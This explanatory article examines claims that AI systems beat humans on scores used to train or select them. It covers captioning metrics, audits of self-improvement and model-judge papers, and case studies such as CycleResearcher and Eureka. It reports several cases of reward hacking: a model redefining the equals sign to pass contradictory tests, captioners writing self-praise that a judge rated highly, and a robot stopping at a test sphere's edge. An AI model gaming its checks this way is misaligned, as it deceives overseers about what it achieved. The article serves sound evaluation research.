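# Judging claims that AI beats humans when the score is the one the system was trained on

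## What it means to beat humans on a training metric

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use scores to shape much of what those systems do. A procedure scores each output, and the developers adjust the system until high-scoring outputs become common. Some papers then compare the finished system with people on the same score and report that the system did better. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the developers have adjusted the system towards the score thousands of times, while the people have usually never heard of it. How much this weakens the result varies considerably from case to case.

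### How a score shapes a system

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A model, such as a language model, makes several attempts at a task. A scoring rule rates each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. This score is called the *training reward*. The algorithm cannot distinguish a higher score that came from doing the task better from one that came from something else the scoring rule happens to favour.

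A score can also shape results without being used for training. Developers often build several versions of a system and keep the one that scores best, or choose settings the same way. In *best-of-n selection*, the system produces n candidates for a single task and the developers keep the one with the highest score. A *development score* is any score, including the training reward, that developers use to train a system or to choose among its versions, settings or outputs.

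The source of the score depends on the task. On a *checkable task*, a program, a proof checker or a physical measurement can establish success. An *open-ended task*, such as writing, research or advice, has no agreed checker, so quality is a matter of judgement. Developers who want to train on open-ended tasks therefore need a stand-in for that judgement. They can collect human ratings or preferences, train a *reward model* to predict them, and use its predictions as the training reward. They can also use a *model judge*, a language model that grades outputs in training or evaluation. CycleResearcher, a system that writes research papers, was trained on the scores of an automated reviewer. In both cases the score stands in for the *target quality*, the thing a claim is about, such as how good a paper or a picture caption is.

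Even when a task can be checked automatically, passing the check usually, but not always, means that the system did what the designer wanted. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes a programming benchmark built around contradictory tests, which no honest program can pass. One test requires the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The language model GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, and the tricks that models used included redefining the equals sign so that every comparison came out true.

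### Metric claims and task claims

"Scores above humans on metric M" and "is better than humans at task T" are different claims. The first, a metric claim, is a matter of arithmetic and is normally easy to confirm. The second, a task claim, is what headlines report and what most readers care about. To see what lies between them, put the metric and the target quality on a common scale and write every score as quality plus error, M = Q + E. Then:

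M(system) − M(people) = [Q(system) − Q(people)] + [E(system) − E(people)]

The left side is the lead that the paper reports. The first bracket is the lead in quality, and the second is the difference in the metric's error, meaning the points it adds or subtracts for reasons unrelated to quality. If the metric errs equally for the system and the people, the second bracket is zero and the reported lead is real. But training on M raises the system's score in any way it can, including by increasing the error in the system's favor, and does not change the people's error.

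A higher score than humans on the training metric supports the claim that a system beats humans at the task only under certain conditions. The metric must track the target quality on outputs like those the system produces after training, not merely on the ordinary outputs used to validate it. Its errors must not favour the system, or must be small compared with the system's lead. The comparison should use *held-out tasks*, which played no part in training or in choosing the system's version, settings or outputs. The *human baseline*, the measured human performance, has to come from people who were trying to do the task.

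Two kinds of evidence bear directly on the error terms. An *independent grader* has errors unrelated to those of the development score, so a lead inflated by the score's peculiarities should shrink under that grader. In a *blind human evaluation*, people compare outputs without knowing which ones came from the system. If a paper offers neither, its metric claim may be true while its task claim lacks support.

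### Image captioning, 2015 to 2026

Image captioning, the task of describing a picture in words, is an early example. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, paid crowdworkers to write at least five captions for each of a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and set up a server to score competing systems against them. Two of the server's metrics, BLEU and CIDEr, compare a system's caption with the human reference captions and don't use the picture. BLEU, which came from machine translation, measures what share of the caption's word sequences (one to four words long) also occur in the references, with a penalty for captions that are too short. CIDEr gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the whole collection, so that "giraffe" counts for more than "on a", and averages the similarity between the caption's weighted sequences and those of each reference.

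For the human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected one extra caption per test picture and scored it as if a system had written it. They acknowledged that there are many equivalent ways to describe the same scene. A person who describes it accurately in unusual words therefore loses points.

Several systems passed the human baseline in that year's captioning challenge. The figures below come from papers by the two teams that tied for first place: *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016), from Google, and *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014), from Microsoft Research.

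| Captions from | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | Judged as good as or better than a human caption | Taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.943 | 0.309 | 27.3% | 31.7% |
| Microsoft Research | 0.912 | 0.291 | 26.8% | 32.2% |
| People | 0.854 | 0.217 | 63.8% | 67.5% |

The system scores above people in the automatic columns but below them in the human columns. People score well below 100% in the human columns because judges compared one person's caption with another's. Fang and colleagues also ran their own comparison, in which crowdworkers rated the system's caption equal to a person's 26.2% of the time and better 7.8% of the time, although the same system equalled or beat people on 12 of the 14 official metrics.

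Circularity explains only part of the discrepancy in 2015. The Google system learned to predict the next word of human captions. Vinyals and colleagues remarked that training on BLEU would have been preferable but was mathematically awkward, since the score changes in jumps and gives the usual training methods no slope to follow. They did use CIDEr to choose settings, notably how many candidate sentences the system keeps while it searches for the best one. The Microsoft team fitted the final stage of its system, which picks one caption from a list, to BLEU. Both metrics were therefore development scores, but the systems were only lightly optimized for them. Most of the discrepancy probably arose because the metrics undervalued human captions, which more careful training would not have fixed.

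The pressure soon increased. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, a paper published at a conference in 2017, found a practical way to use CIDEr as the training reward. For each training picture the model produces two captions. One takes the most probable word at every step, as the model would in normal use. The other draws words at random according to the model's probabilities. The algorithm computes CIDEr for both and adjusts the probability of the random caption in proportion to

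r(random caption) − r(most probable caption),

where r is the CIDEr score. A random caption that beats the model's normal behaviour becomes more likely and one that falls short becomes less likely. The best CIDEr result on the COCO server rose from 104.9 to 114.7 (the field had taken to multiplying scores by 100). The human baseline on that scale was 85.4, so the machine lead had grown from about 9 points in the challenge to about 29.

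Rennie and colleagues also trained otherwise identical models on different metrics, and each metric rose most in the model trained on it. In the clearest case, training on METEOR, another word-matching metric, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 while CIDEr dropped from 90.9 to 80.5. The reward also had a loophole. In early runs, much of the gain came from trivial fragments such as "with a". This happened even though the version of CIDEr in use already had safeguards against what Chen and colleagues had called gaming, a high automatic score for a sentence that people judge to be poor. Counting the end of the sentence as a word closed the loophole. It was easy to spot because the output was visibly broken, but a subtler loophole might have gone unnoticed.

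By 2020, the claim of beating humans on a metric had become a claim of matching them at the task. *VIVO* (2020), a Microsoft captioning paper, reported a CIDEr score above the human one on nocaps, a benchmark for describing unfamiliar objects. Microsoft's announcement, *Azure Cognitive Services has achieved human parity in image captioning* (2020), made the broader claim in its title and mentioned the benchmark only in the text.

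A year later, *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) re-tested human and machine captions on 500 COCO test pictures. Raters scored one human and four machine captions for each picture, in shuffled order, for accuracy and for coverage of what matters in the picture. The human captions averaged 4.56 out of 5 and the best system's averaged 4.25, a gap far larger than the margin of error. On the CIDEr metric, the same system scored 141.8 and people scored 111.5, and the human baseline ranked 250th on the public COCO leaderboard, which used CIDEr. CIDEr can score a more informative caption lower. For one picture, two systems described a red fire hydrant spraying water on a street and scored 139.2 and 205.2, while the person who added that the spray was making a rainbow scored 120.5. The raters were four of the paper's authors, which is a weakness,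 but they did not know who or what had written each caption, and they agreed closely with one another.

Later evidence of a different kind, from a different system, did support the task claim. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 anonymous head-to-head votes on long, detailed captions and found that the best models, including GPT-4o, matched or surpassed people. The human captions were carefully written descriptions, which are harder to beat than the crowdworkers' single sentences. CIDEr's ranking of the models correlated at −0.279 with the ranking from human votes, worse than chance and far worse than preferring the longer caption (0.710). GPT-4o acting as a judge reached 0.930. CIDEr relies on word matching, which works poorly for paragraph-length captions because two good ones may share few phrases.

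*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) still treats CIDEr as the goal, criticizing ordinary training for not optimizing it directly. For detailed captions, though, model judges have largely replaced CIDEr as both reward and measure, and the same problem has recurred. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained small captioning models on a model judge's 0-to-10 ratings. The models drifted into writing captions that praised themselves instead of describing the picture, and the judge gave these captions high ratings. When a different, stronger model compared them with human captions, the self-praising captions won 4.0% of the time.

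### Why circularity is a matter of degree

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is a sound warning, but taken literally it would mean that nearly every training run in the field relied on a bad measure, including those that plainly produced better systems. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He has studied why they drove progress despite their faults.

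Raising an imperfect score also raises the quality behind it, but only up to a point, which differs from metric to metric. Pushing the score past that point is called *overoptimization*. When Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr, the other three metrics they tracked also improved, and the captions for odd photographs, such as one of a blue boat beside a building, looked more accurate to them. The other metrics also count matching words, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the captions got better. Stronger evidence comes from Kasai and colleagues, who found that CIDEr ranked their four machine systems in the same order as human raters did and was wrong only about where people ranked among them. A score can therefore help developers choose between two versions of a captioner and still be useless for deciding whether either one beats a person.

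The amount of optimization matters too. A system trained on CIDEr for many thousands of steps has far more chances to exploit the metric's errors than one that only had a single search setting chosen by CIDEr, as the Google team's did in 2015. It also matters how much the final measure differs from the reward. Huang and colleagues report that their main system, which they trained on specific pass-or-fail checks instead of overall ratings, beats captions by human experts. The model that decided those contests was not the one that applied the checks in training. That is better than reusing the reward, though two language models may well share biases that people do not. In some tasks, such as winning at chess, there may be no difference between the reward and the final measure, because the reward is the goal.

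A reported lead over people is therefore weaker evidence when the system was trained on the same score, but it doesn't show that the system is worse. The system may also be better at the task, and the training may be the reason. In the 2015 captioning challenge, the evidence against the systems was the human judges' verdict. The teams' tuning on BLEU and CIDEr was only a reason to seek that verdict.

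## How often papers report results on their own training metric

Nobody seems to have counted the papers that claim to beat humans on a score that also trained the system or chose its outputs. Searches of arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, turn up no such count, although a medical or other specialist journal may have published one. Earlier complaints about the general problem mostly lack numbers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of language-understanding benchmarks, describes a "distressing tendency" among many researchers to claim superhuman performance. It concludes that the evidence at the time could not show whether systems or people were better. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), Leech, Vazquez and colleagues list 44 ways to inflate a result, such as tuning a system further after seeing its test score, or training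 it from many random starting points and keeping the best. They state that the list gives examples and does not measure how often the practices occur.

A direct count would have to record whether each paper compared its system with people and whether the score used in that comparison was also used to develop the system. A few audits have counted something similar, but none recorded both.

### Self-improving systems

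*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) comes closest to a direct count. It covers studies of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself or to a related system, and a development score determines which changes are kept. Every such study therefore has a development score, and its researchers must choose between reporting that score and testing the finished system on something else.

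On 17 October 2026 Chen and her co-authors' search of arXiv titles and abstracts for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants returned 173 records.

They excluded surveys, position papers, pure theory and benchmarks with no improving system of their own. That left 114 studies that had run a loop and evaluated the outcome, including those whose loops failed. Of these, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving, and the other 24 mention the idea only as motivation.

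In 8 of the 90 studies, the headline number came wholly from the tasks or the signal that had selected the changes. In another 21 it came partly from them, bringing the total to 32%. "Partly" covers averages that mix development tasks with fresh ones, as well as hidden tests run on the development tasks. The studies were also coded for whether they tested the system on held-out tasks, and 54 (60%) did. Another 27 had partial or unclear separation. In 14 of these the test tasks were also used for some selection, in 5 only part of the headline result was on held-out tasks, and 8 did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop. The remaining 9 studies reported results only on the development tasks.

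Held-out tasks are less reassuring when the grader resembles the one used in development. In 34 of the 90 studies, the development score came at least partly from a model judge, a reward model or the system's own judgement, and in 14 the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests. In 65 studies the tasks were checkable, and programs, simulators or reference answers did nearly all of the final grading. The other 25 included open-ended tasks. For the final test, one of these used only human raters, four used only a model judge, and 15 combined several kinds of grader. The other five had no test beyond the development tasks. A claim that AI beats people at writing or research would fall in this open-ended group, where there is often no program or answer key to grade the work.

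In 24 of the 114 studies, a gain on the development score carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. One robotics project ran for 123 rounds and kept accepting changes that passed its tests, yet the robot never completed the target task. The tests counted the robot as having reached something if it came within a sphere around it, and the agent learned to stop right at the sphere's edge. The 24 cases do not give a failure rate, because 64 of the 90 self-described studies lack the paired scores that would reveal such a gap.

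### Why the first coding looked more favourable

The figures for the 90 studies probably make the field look better than it is. An AI assistant read each paper and proposed every code, citing the supporting passage. A person who had not seen those codes then coded 30 randomly chosen studies, one of which later proved ineligible, leaving 29. The person's codes differed from the AI's 177 times. A third reader settled each disagreement without knowing which code was the AI's, and chose the person's code 174 times.

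| | First AI-assisted coding (29 studies) | After adjudication (same 29) | Other 85 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline uses the development score, wholly or partly | 28% | 45% | 28% |
| Tested on held-out tasks | 66% | 41% | 64% |
| Tested on tasks at least partly separate from development | 93% | 83% | 94% |

The human coder was stricter than the AI assistant about what counts as separation. Chen and colleagues later tightened their rules, and the changes suggest where the assistant had been lenient. Under the new rules, using test tasks to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the system), a setting or even a default disqualifies those tasks. A headline score that includes any development task counts as partly a development score. Papers often put these details in an appendix, far from the sentence that introduces the test set.

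Under the tighter rules, the AI-assisted coding of the sampled studies came within four points of the adjudicated figures on all three rows. But the rules came out of disagreements over those same studies, so the match is a result on development data. The other 85 studies went through the tighter rules too, and their figures still resemble the uncorrected first pass. If the coding overstates their use of held-out tasks by the same 25 points, about 40% of all 114 studies tested on such tasks, rather than the recorded 58%. This adjustment is rough because the sample is small. The 95% intervals are 26% to 59% around the adjudicated 41% and 28% to 62% around the 45% for headlines.

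The reliability figures point the same way. Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The two coders scored 0.90 on whether a study's tasks were checkable, 0.30 on whether the headline used the development score, and 0.18 on the separation of the test tasks when coded in full detail. One coder was an AI assistant and the other a person, so these scores don't measure how well two people would agree.

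The sampling frame is also narrow. A study enters only if its title or abstract contains the phrase, so a captioning system trained on CIDEr would never appear. In addition, 106 of the 173 records date from the seven weeks before the search. Chen and colleagues also applied the same codebook to 20 works that an earlier survey had picked as representative, 18 of them outside the search results. The headline result rested entirely on the development score in 4 of these and partly in 3, and 9 tested on held-out tasks. The pattern is therefore probably not limited to papers that use the label, though 20 hand-picked works cannot establish a rate. Practice may also be improving. Among the studies that use the label, 66% of those posted from September 2026 onwards tested on held-out tasks, compared with 46% of the earlier ones, but the interval for that difference runs from −3 to 40 points.

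The audit covers only one young field, where somewhere between a quarter and three-fifths of studies rest their headline result at least partly on a development score. None of its items records a comparison with people, so the rate among papers that claim to beat humans could be higher or lower.

### Model judges, human baselines and BLEU

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) looked at papers that use a model judge to compare systems. He fixed five search queries before reading anything, collected 628 arXiv papers from 2024 to 2026, and drew 320 at random.

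 312 of these could be coded, and 227 turned out to contain a comparison of the right kind. Of the 227:

- 91.2% name the judge model
- 70.0% give the number of test items
- 45.8% report some measure of uncertainty
- 38.8% specify the judge's version
- 19.8% state whether the evaluation was repeated
- 15.9% control for the order in which the judge sees the answers

The caption of Anand's table gives the base as 92 papers, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of papers only for 227.

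Nine in ten papers name the judge, so a reader can often check whether the same model supplied the training reward, if the paper also describes the training. Anand's published rates do not cover how often the two are the same, so we cannot tell from them how many of the 227 comparisons are circular. The rates do cover how often papers omit other details, such as the judge's version. Without the version, it is hard to tell whether the same model graded both the training runs and the final test.

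Anand's coding was more reliable than the self-improvement audit's first pass, perhaps because the questions were easier. A language model had to quote evidence for each answer or record "not stated", and a person working blind then coded 30 of the papers. The two agreed 88% of the time (κ = 0.73), but agreement was weaker (κ = 0.45) on whether a paper specified the judge's version. Anand had already discarded two simpler programs that searched for text patterns. They could not distinguish training runs from evaluation runs, or models that supplied data from models that judged, and a count of circular claims depends on both distinctions.

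*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 36 used a judge from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 used only GPT judges. The review warns that a GPT judge grading another GPT model's text will tend to pass errors that neither model recognizes. The same concern applies when the training reward and the final grade come from models in the same family, even if the models have different names.

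Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed how human baselines are reported in the 101 papers behind the benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that answer questions about pictures. GPT-4o located the relevant passages, and an author checked every entry against the source. Only 49 of the papers report a human baseline, and 47 of those give a numerical score. More than half of the 49 omit the number of participants. One paper mentions a time limit for participants, and one gives the screen resolution.

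These papers introduce benchmarks and mostly do not claim that a system beats anyone.

 

The count measures how often a later claim can use a published human score. For the other 52 benchmarks, a developer who wants to claim that a system beats people has to supply both the human score and the machine's.

The oldest count concerns BLEU, the word-matching metric from the captioning challenge. Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino annotated the evaluations in 769 machine translation papers for *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021). Chen and colleagues summarize the result as a growing reliance on differences in BLEU scores, without significance tests or human evaluation. This finding doesn't show how many of the systems had also been tuned on BLEU, or how many of the papers compared a system with people.

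### How to run the missing audit

A direct audit would start with papers that claim AI beats humans. Leech and colleagues cite a similar count for a related claim, that machine learning beats standard numerical methods for solving partial differential equations. Of the papers making that claim, 79% used a weak baseline for the comparison.

To find claims that AI matches or beats people, the auditor could search titles and abstracts over a fixed period for phrases such as "superhuman", "human-level" and "outperforms experts", then draw papers at random from the results. A large search is feasible. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far the models tested in academic papers trail the best available ones, processed 112,303 papers and kept 18,574. Medicine was among the largest groups in that collection, so it would be sensible to sample each field separately. To catch claims that the search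 misses, the auditor could also read a random batch of papers without the phrases, since some papers give the human score in a table but not in the abstract. The auditor could also read any announcement that accompanies a sampled paper, since it may make a broader claim than the paper does, as Microsoft's did for captioning.

Five items would be enough:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Claim | Higher score than people on a metric, or better than people at the task |
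| Role of the headline score in development | Training reward; used to choose versions, settings or outputs; neither; not stated |
| Test tasks | Held out; used in training or in some choice; not stated |
| Final grader | Program or measurement; reference answers; people, blind or not; model judge, and its relation to any judge used in development |
| Attempts per task | How many the system and the people each made, and who or what picked the one that counted |

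The second item separates training from selection, which the self-improvement audit combined, because the two put different amounts of pressure on a score. The fifth is included because selection can help one side more than the other. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind comparison of research ideas in which the AI side generated many ideas and submitted a selection of them, while each person contributed one. Selection can also help people. In a research-engineering benchmark from the same survey, the 32-hour human result is the best of four eight-hour attempts. The auditor should also note whether each task is checkable, since a high score on the training reward may be good evidence when the reward is the goal.

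Papers that don't state their training metric need a separate code, "not stated". Counting them all as not circular gives a lower bound on the rate of circular claims, and counting them all as circular gives an upper bound. If the bounds are far apart, the main finding is that too many papers fail to disclose their training metric.

The sample size follows from the usual formula for a proportion,

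n = z² p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the true rate, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The worst case is p = 0.5, which for a margin of five points gives 384.2, or 385 papers. If the true rate were 30%, 323 would do. These are papers that contain an eligible claim, so the initial draw has to be larger. Anand drew 320 papers to get 227 usable ones, and at that yield an auditor would need to draw about 545. Reporting open-ended tasks separately, with a looser margin of ten points, takes at least 97 papers on such tasks.

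Coding errors could easily exceed that margin, since the AI-assisted pass was off by 25 points on held-out tasks. Two people should code each paper independently, quoting the passage that supports each code, and a third should settle their disagreements. A pilot on about 30 papers would show whether two people can agree on these items.

An AI assistant could code every paper while people code only a random subset, and the AI's overall rate could then be shifted by the average difference found in the subset. This saves work only if the two agree often enough. On held-out tasks, the assistant and the person in the self-improvement audit disagreed in 33% of studies, and the average difference was 25 points. The variance of the correction, per paper that people read, is then about 0.33 − 0.25² ≈ 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.41 × 0.59 ≈ 0.24 from using the human codes alone. At that level of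 agreement, the assistant's codes would not reduce the number of papers people need to read, and people would have to read all 385 for the items on scores and test tasks. The assistant could still find the relevant passages and code easier items, such as whether a task is checkable.

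## Finding out what the score was used for

The first step in judging a claim is to trace every use the developers made of the headline score, from collecting the training data to reporting the final results. A paper may call the score by different names, so the "quality filter" in the data section and the "reviewer" in the results may be the same model.

### Six ways a metric becomes a development score

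The most direct use is as the reward in reinforcement learning, where every update pushes the system towards the score.

Developers can get much the same effect by training on *preference pairs*. They sample several outputs for one task, score them, and label a high scorer "preferred" and a low scorer "rejected". An algorithm such as direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. No reward appears in the formula, and the word "preference" can make it seem that people ranked the outputs. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that this kind of training can raise a score while pushing an image model away from the realistic images it had learned to produce. One of their scores checks only whether the lettering in a picture is correct, so the rest of the picture can get worse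 without affecting the score. They warn that the damage is harder to notice with a score that rates the whole picture.

Developers can also use the score earlier, to filter the training data. They score a pool of examples and train only on some of them, usually the best, so the system learns to imitate high-scoring work even if the score plays no further part in training. Some filters instead remove the examples on which the system scores well. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a model for empathetic conversation and used a reward model to compare its replies with reference replies. They discarded the conversations that their model already handled reliably well, so the reward model's judgements determined what the system practised on.

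Best-of-n selection affects which outputs are included in the reported results but leaves the model unchanged. Papers may call it reranking, test-time compute or rejection sampling, though rejection sampling can also mean filtering outputs for further training.

Developers also choose a checkpoint, a prompt and settings, generally by comparing scores. If they compare headline scores on the test tasks, the result partly reflects that choice, and the effect grows with the number of alternatives they try.

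Some benchmarks keep the test answers on a server that returns only a score. This prevents developers from training on the answers, but they can still submit many versions and report the best one.

A paper may not mention one of these uses at all. How much to read into that depends on how often authors would leave it out. Let p be the share of comparable papers that use the score in a particular way, and q the share of those that fail to mention it. If papers that don't use the score that way never mention it either, the share of silent papers that did use it is

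pq / (pq + 1 − p).

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is often central to the paper, so authors rarely omit it. If half of papers used the score for reinforcement learning (p = 0.5) and 2% of those didn't mention it (q = 0.02), then about 2% of the papers that don't mention it used the score that way. Choosing a checkpoint is routine and dull to write about, so authors omit it more often. If 90% of papers used the score to choose a checkpoint (p = 0.9) and half of those didn't mention it (q = 0.5), the share is 82%. These inputs are guesses, but the contrast would remain even if they changed a lot.

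| Use of the score | Where authors usually disclose it | What to assume if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in reinforcement learning | Method section, under "reward" or "objective"; training curves that plot the score | Not used, if the paper describes the training in full. Unknown, if the system builds on a commercial model with undisclosed training |
| Ranking preference pairs | The part of the method section on building the data | If the paper doesn't say who ranked the pairs, a model did, possibly the one that graded the results |
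| Filtering training data | Data section or appendix, under "curation" or "quality filtering" | Unknown. If the authors give a threshold but don't name the score, treat it as the headline score |
| Best-of-n selection | Evaluation settings; figure captions; "samples per task" | Unknown. Don't assume one output per task unless the authors state it |
| Choice of checkpoint, prompt or settings | Appendix on settings; published code | The headline score chose them, unless the authors name separate tasks for this purpose |
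| Repeated submission to a test server | Footnotes; the leaderboard's history | The developers submitted several versions and reported the best |

### CycleResearcher

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used one model to train a paper-writing system, select its papers and grade them. The grader, CycleReviewer, is a language model they trained on reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. It simulates several reviewers, who each give the paper an overall score from 1 to 10, and averages their scores. Weng and colleagues claimed that it predicts a paper's score more accurately than an individual human reviewer does.

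The paper-writing model, CycleResearcher, first learned to imitate 12,696 accepted papers. Weng and colleagues then took the reference lists of 4,152 recent machine learning papers and had the model write three papers from each list. CycleReviewer scored all three, and they paired the highest-scoring paper, marked as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, marked as rejected. They trained the model on these pairs, then repeated the process with the updated model.

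| Papers | Average score from CycleReviewer | Average score from human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at conferences | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| Submitted to ICLR 2024 | – | 5.5 |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | – |
| CycleResearcher, without selection | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist, an earlier paper-writing system | 4.31 | 3.6 |

Without selection, the system led human preprints by 0.12 points. Before preference training, the same model had scored 5.12, below the preprints, so the lead appeared only after Weng and colleagues trained the system on scores from its grader, CycleReviewer. CycleReviewer's score alone can't show whether the papers improved. The largest model, with 123 billion parameters, didn't lead the preprints even after preference training, when it scored about 5.1.

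Selection had a much larger effect. When CycleReviewer picked the best of 100 generated papers, the average score rose to 7.02, which is 1.33 points above the average for accepted papers.

Weng and colleagues then gave ten of the selected papers to three experts in natural language processing who had all reviewed for conferences. The experts spent about half an hour on each paper and gave an average score of 4.8, which is below the average for ICLR 2024 submissions and 1.6 points below the average for accepted papers.

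This comparison with human papers is imperfect because the averages of 5.5 and 6.4 came from the conference's own reviewers, and the three experts may have been harsher. But the experts also graded ten AI Scientist papers, so the two AI systems can be compared using the same graders. CycleReviewer scored CycleResearcher's selected papers 2.71 points higher than AI Scientist's, while the experts scored them 1.2 points higher, less than half that lead. The smaller lead still suggests that CycleResearcher was better than its predecessor, though ten papers from each system allow only a rough estimate.

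A more basic problem with treating any of these scores as a measure of research quality is that CycleResearcher ran no experiments. Weng and colleagues had the model fabricate its results to speed up training, so a high score could reflect convincing invented findings. In an appendix they included one paper whose experiments AI Scientist did carry out, but the averages in the table don't come from papers like that.

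The paper discloses nearly all of this. Its method section explains how CycleReviewer built the preference pairs, and its results section identifies CycleReviewer as the grader. The appendix on limitations states that the model invented the results and warns that the model could exploit loopholes in the reviewer without improving the research.

They also softened the headline claim. They described the score of 5.36 as "surpassing the preprint level of 5.24 from human experts" in the abstract of the 2024 preprint. When *CycleResearcher* was published at ICLR in 2025, they wrote in the abstract that the papers showed "some competitiveness in terms of simulated review scores". The published wording is a fair claim about the metric, but the preprint wording could lead readers to conclude that the system beat humans at the task itself, which the experts' grades don't support.

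### Eureka

A score can closely guide a search without making the result worthless. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions, which are short programs that score a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns. They judged each reward function by training a robot with it and measuring the robot's performance on F, a task metric that came with the benchmark. For a humanoid that has to run as fast as possible, F is forward speed. For most of the robot-hand tasks, F records whether the hands succeeded, for instance in opening a pair of scissors.

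GPT-4's parameters never changed. In each round it wrote 16 candidate functions, and the system trained a robot with each one that ran. GPT-4 based the next 16 on the candidate with the highest F, which went into its prompt with a record of how F and the parts of the reward had changed during training. Ma and colleagues ran this five-round search five times from scratch, which allowed for 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidates per task.

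The Eureka paper reports that the winning reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Its results section says Eureka matched or exceeded the human level on 24 of the 29, which is also 83%, so the headline figure seems to include ties.

F was clearly a development score, so the value of the result depends on what Ma and colleagues ran again after the search. During the search, each candidate got a single training run. Training is partly random, so the best of so many candidates probably had a lucky run as well as a good design. For the reported figure, Ma and colleagues trained five new robots with the winning function, took each robot's highest F across ten checkpoints, and averaged the five values. They scored the human-written functions the same way. Retraining removes most of the luck from the winner's score, although a little would remain if they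 also used the new runs to choose which of the five restarts to report.

The task, the metric and the learning algorithm all stayed the same, so the re-run supports the claim that Eureka's function trains a robot to a higher F on this task than the expert's function does. It doesn't show that the function would work on another task. Ma and colleagues didn't change the learning algorithm's settings, which had been tuned for the human-written functions and so probably favoured them.

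Ma and colleagues also tried a humanoid in a different simulator, where Eureka scored 7.68 and the official human-written function scored 5.92. But Eureka ran a new search there, again guided by forward speed, so the result is evidence that the method works in a second simulator but doesn't test any function it wrote for the first.

Eureka's result is stronger than CycleResearcher's mainly because F is much closer to the task than CycleReviewer's score is to good research. But F still leaves out some of what people value in a runner. Ma and colleagues had a person coach a second humanoid by giving GPT-4 written comments on how it ran, then showed 20 students videos of it and the original in random order. A large majority preferred the coached humanoid, which was a little slower but had a steadier gait.

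### Research ideas and peer reviews

Authors sometimes treat a score as a neutral measurement even though it shaped the outputs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that proposes research hypotheses. Its language-model agents compare hypotheses in a tournament and give each one an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. The tournament results guide the agents as they refine old hypotheses and generate new ones.

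Seven biomedical experts supplied 15 research goals and their own best-guess answers. Gottweis and colleagues entered those answers in the tournament and claim in a figure caption that the system surpassed the experts.

Gottweis and colleagues also state that Elo is "not the direct optimization target". This is true in that no algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to raise it, but the tournament that produces the ratings also steers the search, so Elo is a development score here. They ran a blind evaluation in which experts rated hypotheses for 11 problems, but it compared AI systems only with one another, so the claim of beating human experts rests on the system's internal tournament. Laboratory tests supported some of the system's suggestions for leukaemia drugs, which is good evidence that it is useful, though they didn't test whether its ideas are better than an expert's.

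*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025), which describes a system that writes peer reviews, is more circular. Its reward counts features such as criticisms, examples and suggestions, and includes METEOR, the word-matching metric from captioning, which here measures overlap between the review and the manuscript. Taechoyotin and Acuna used this reward to filter the training data, keeping reviews above the 90th percentile, and then to train the model by reinforcement learning. They also used it to compare the model with humans, reporting that the model earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews.

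Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one version of the model on a reward whose weights they had fitted to people's choices between reviews. METEOR received 8.67 of a total weight of 9. They note that a perfect METEOR score isn't desirable, because the review would have to be long enough to contain the whole manuscript. One set of results covers about 5,500 papers, the size of the entire dataset, so it probably includes papers the model was trained on.

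In the abstract that reports the doubled reward, Taechoyotin and Acuna also describe the best AI and human reviews as "comparable in quality" and say their system avoids reviews as bad as the worst human ones. This claim is more modest and more believable, but it still needs to be checked with a grader other than the reward.

### Questions to ask about any paper

The method section, the appendices and the published code usually answer most of these:

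1. What produces the headline score, and does the same model, program or formula appear elsewhere in the paper under another name?
2. Did that score serve as a reward, rank preference pairs or filter the training data?
3. How many outputs did the system produce for each task, and who or what picked the one that counted?
4. Which score chose the checkpoint, prompt and settings, and on which tasks?
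5. If there was a test server, how many versions did the developers submit?
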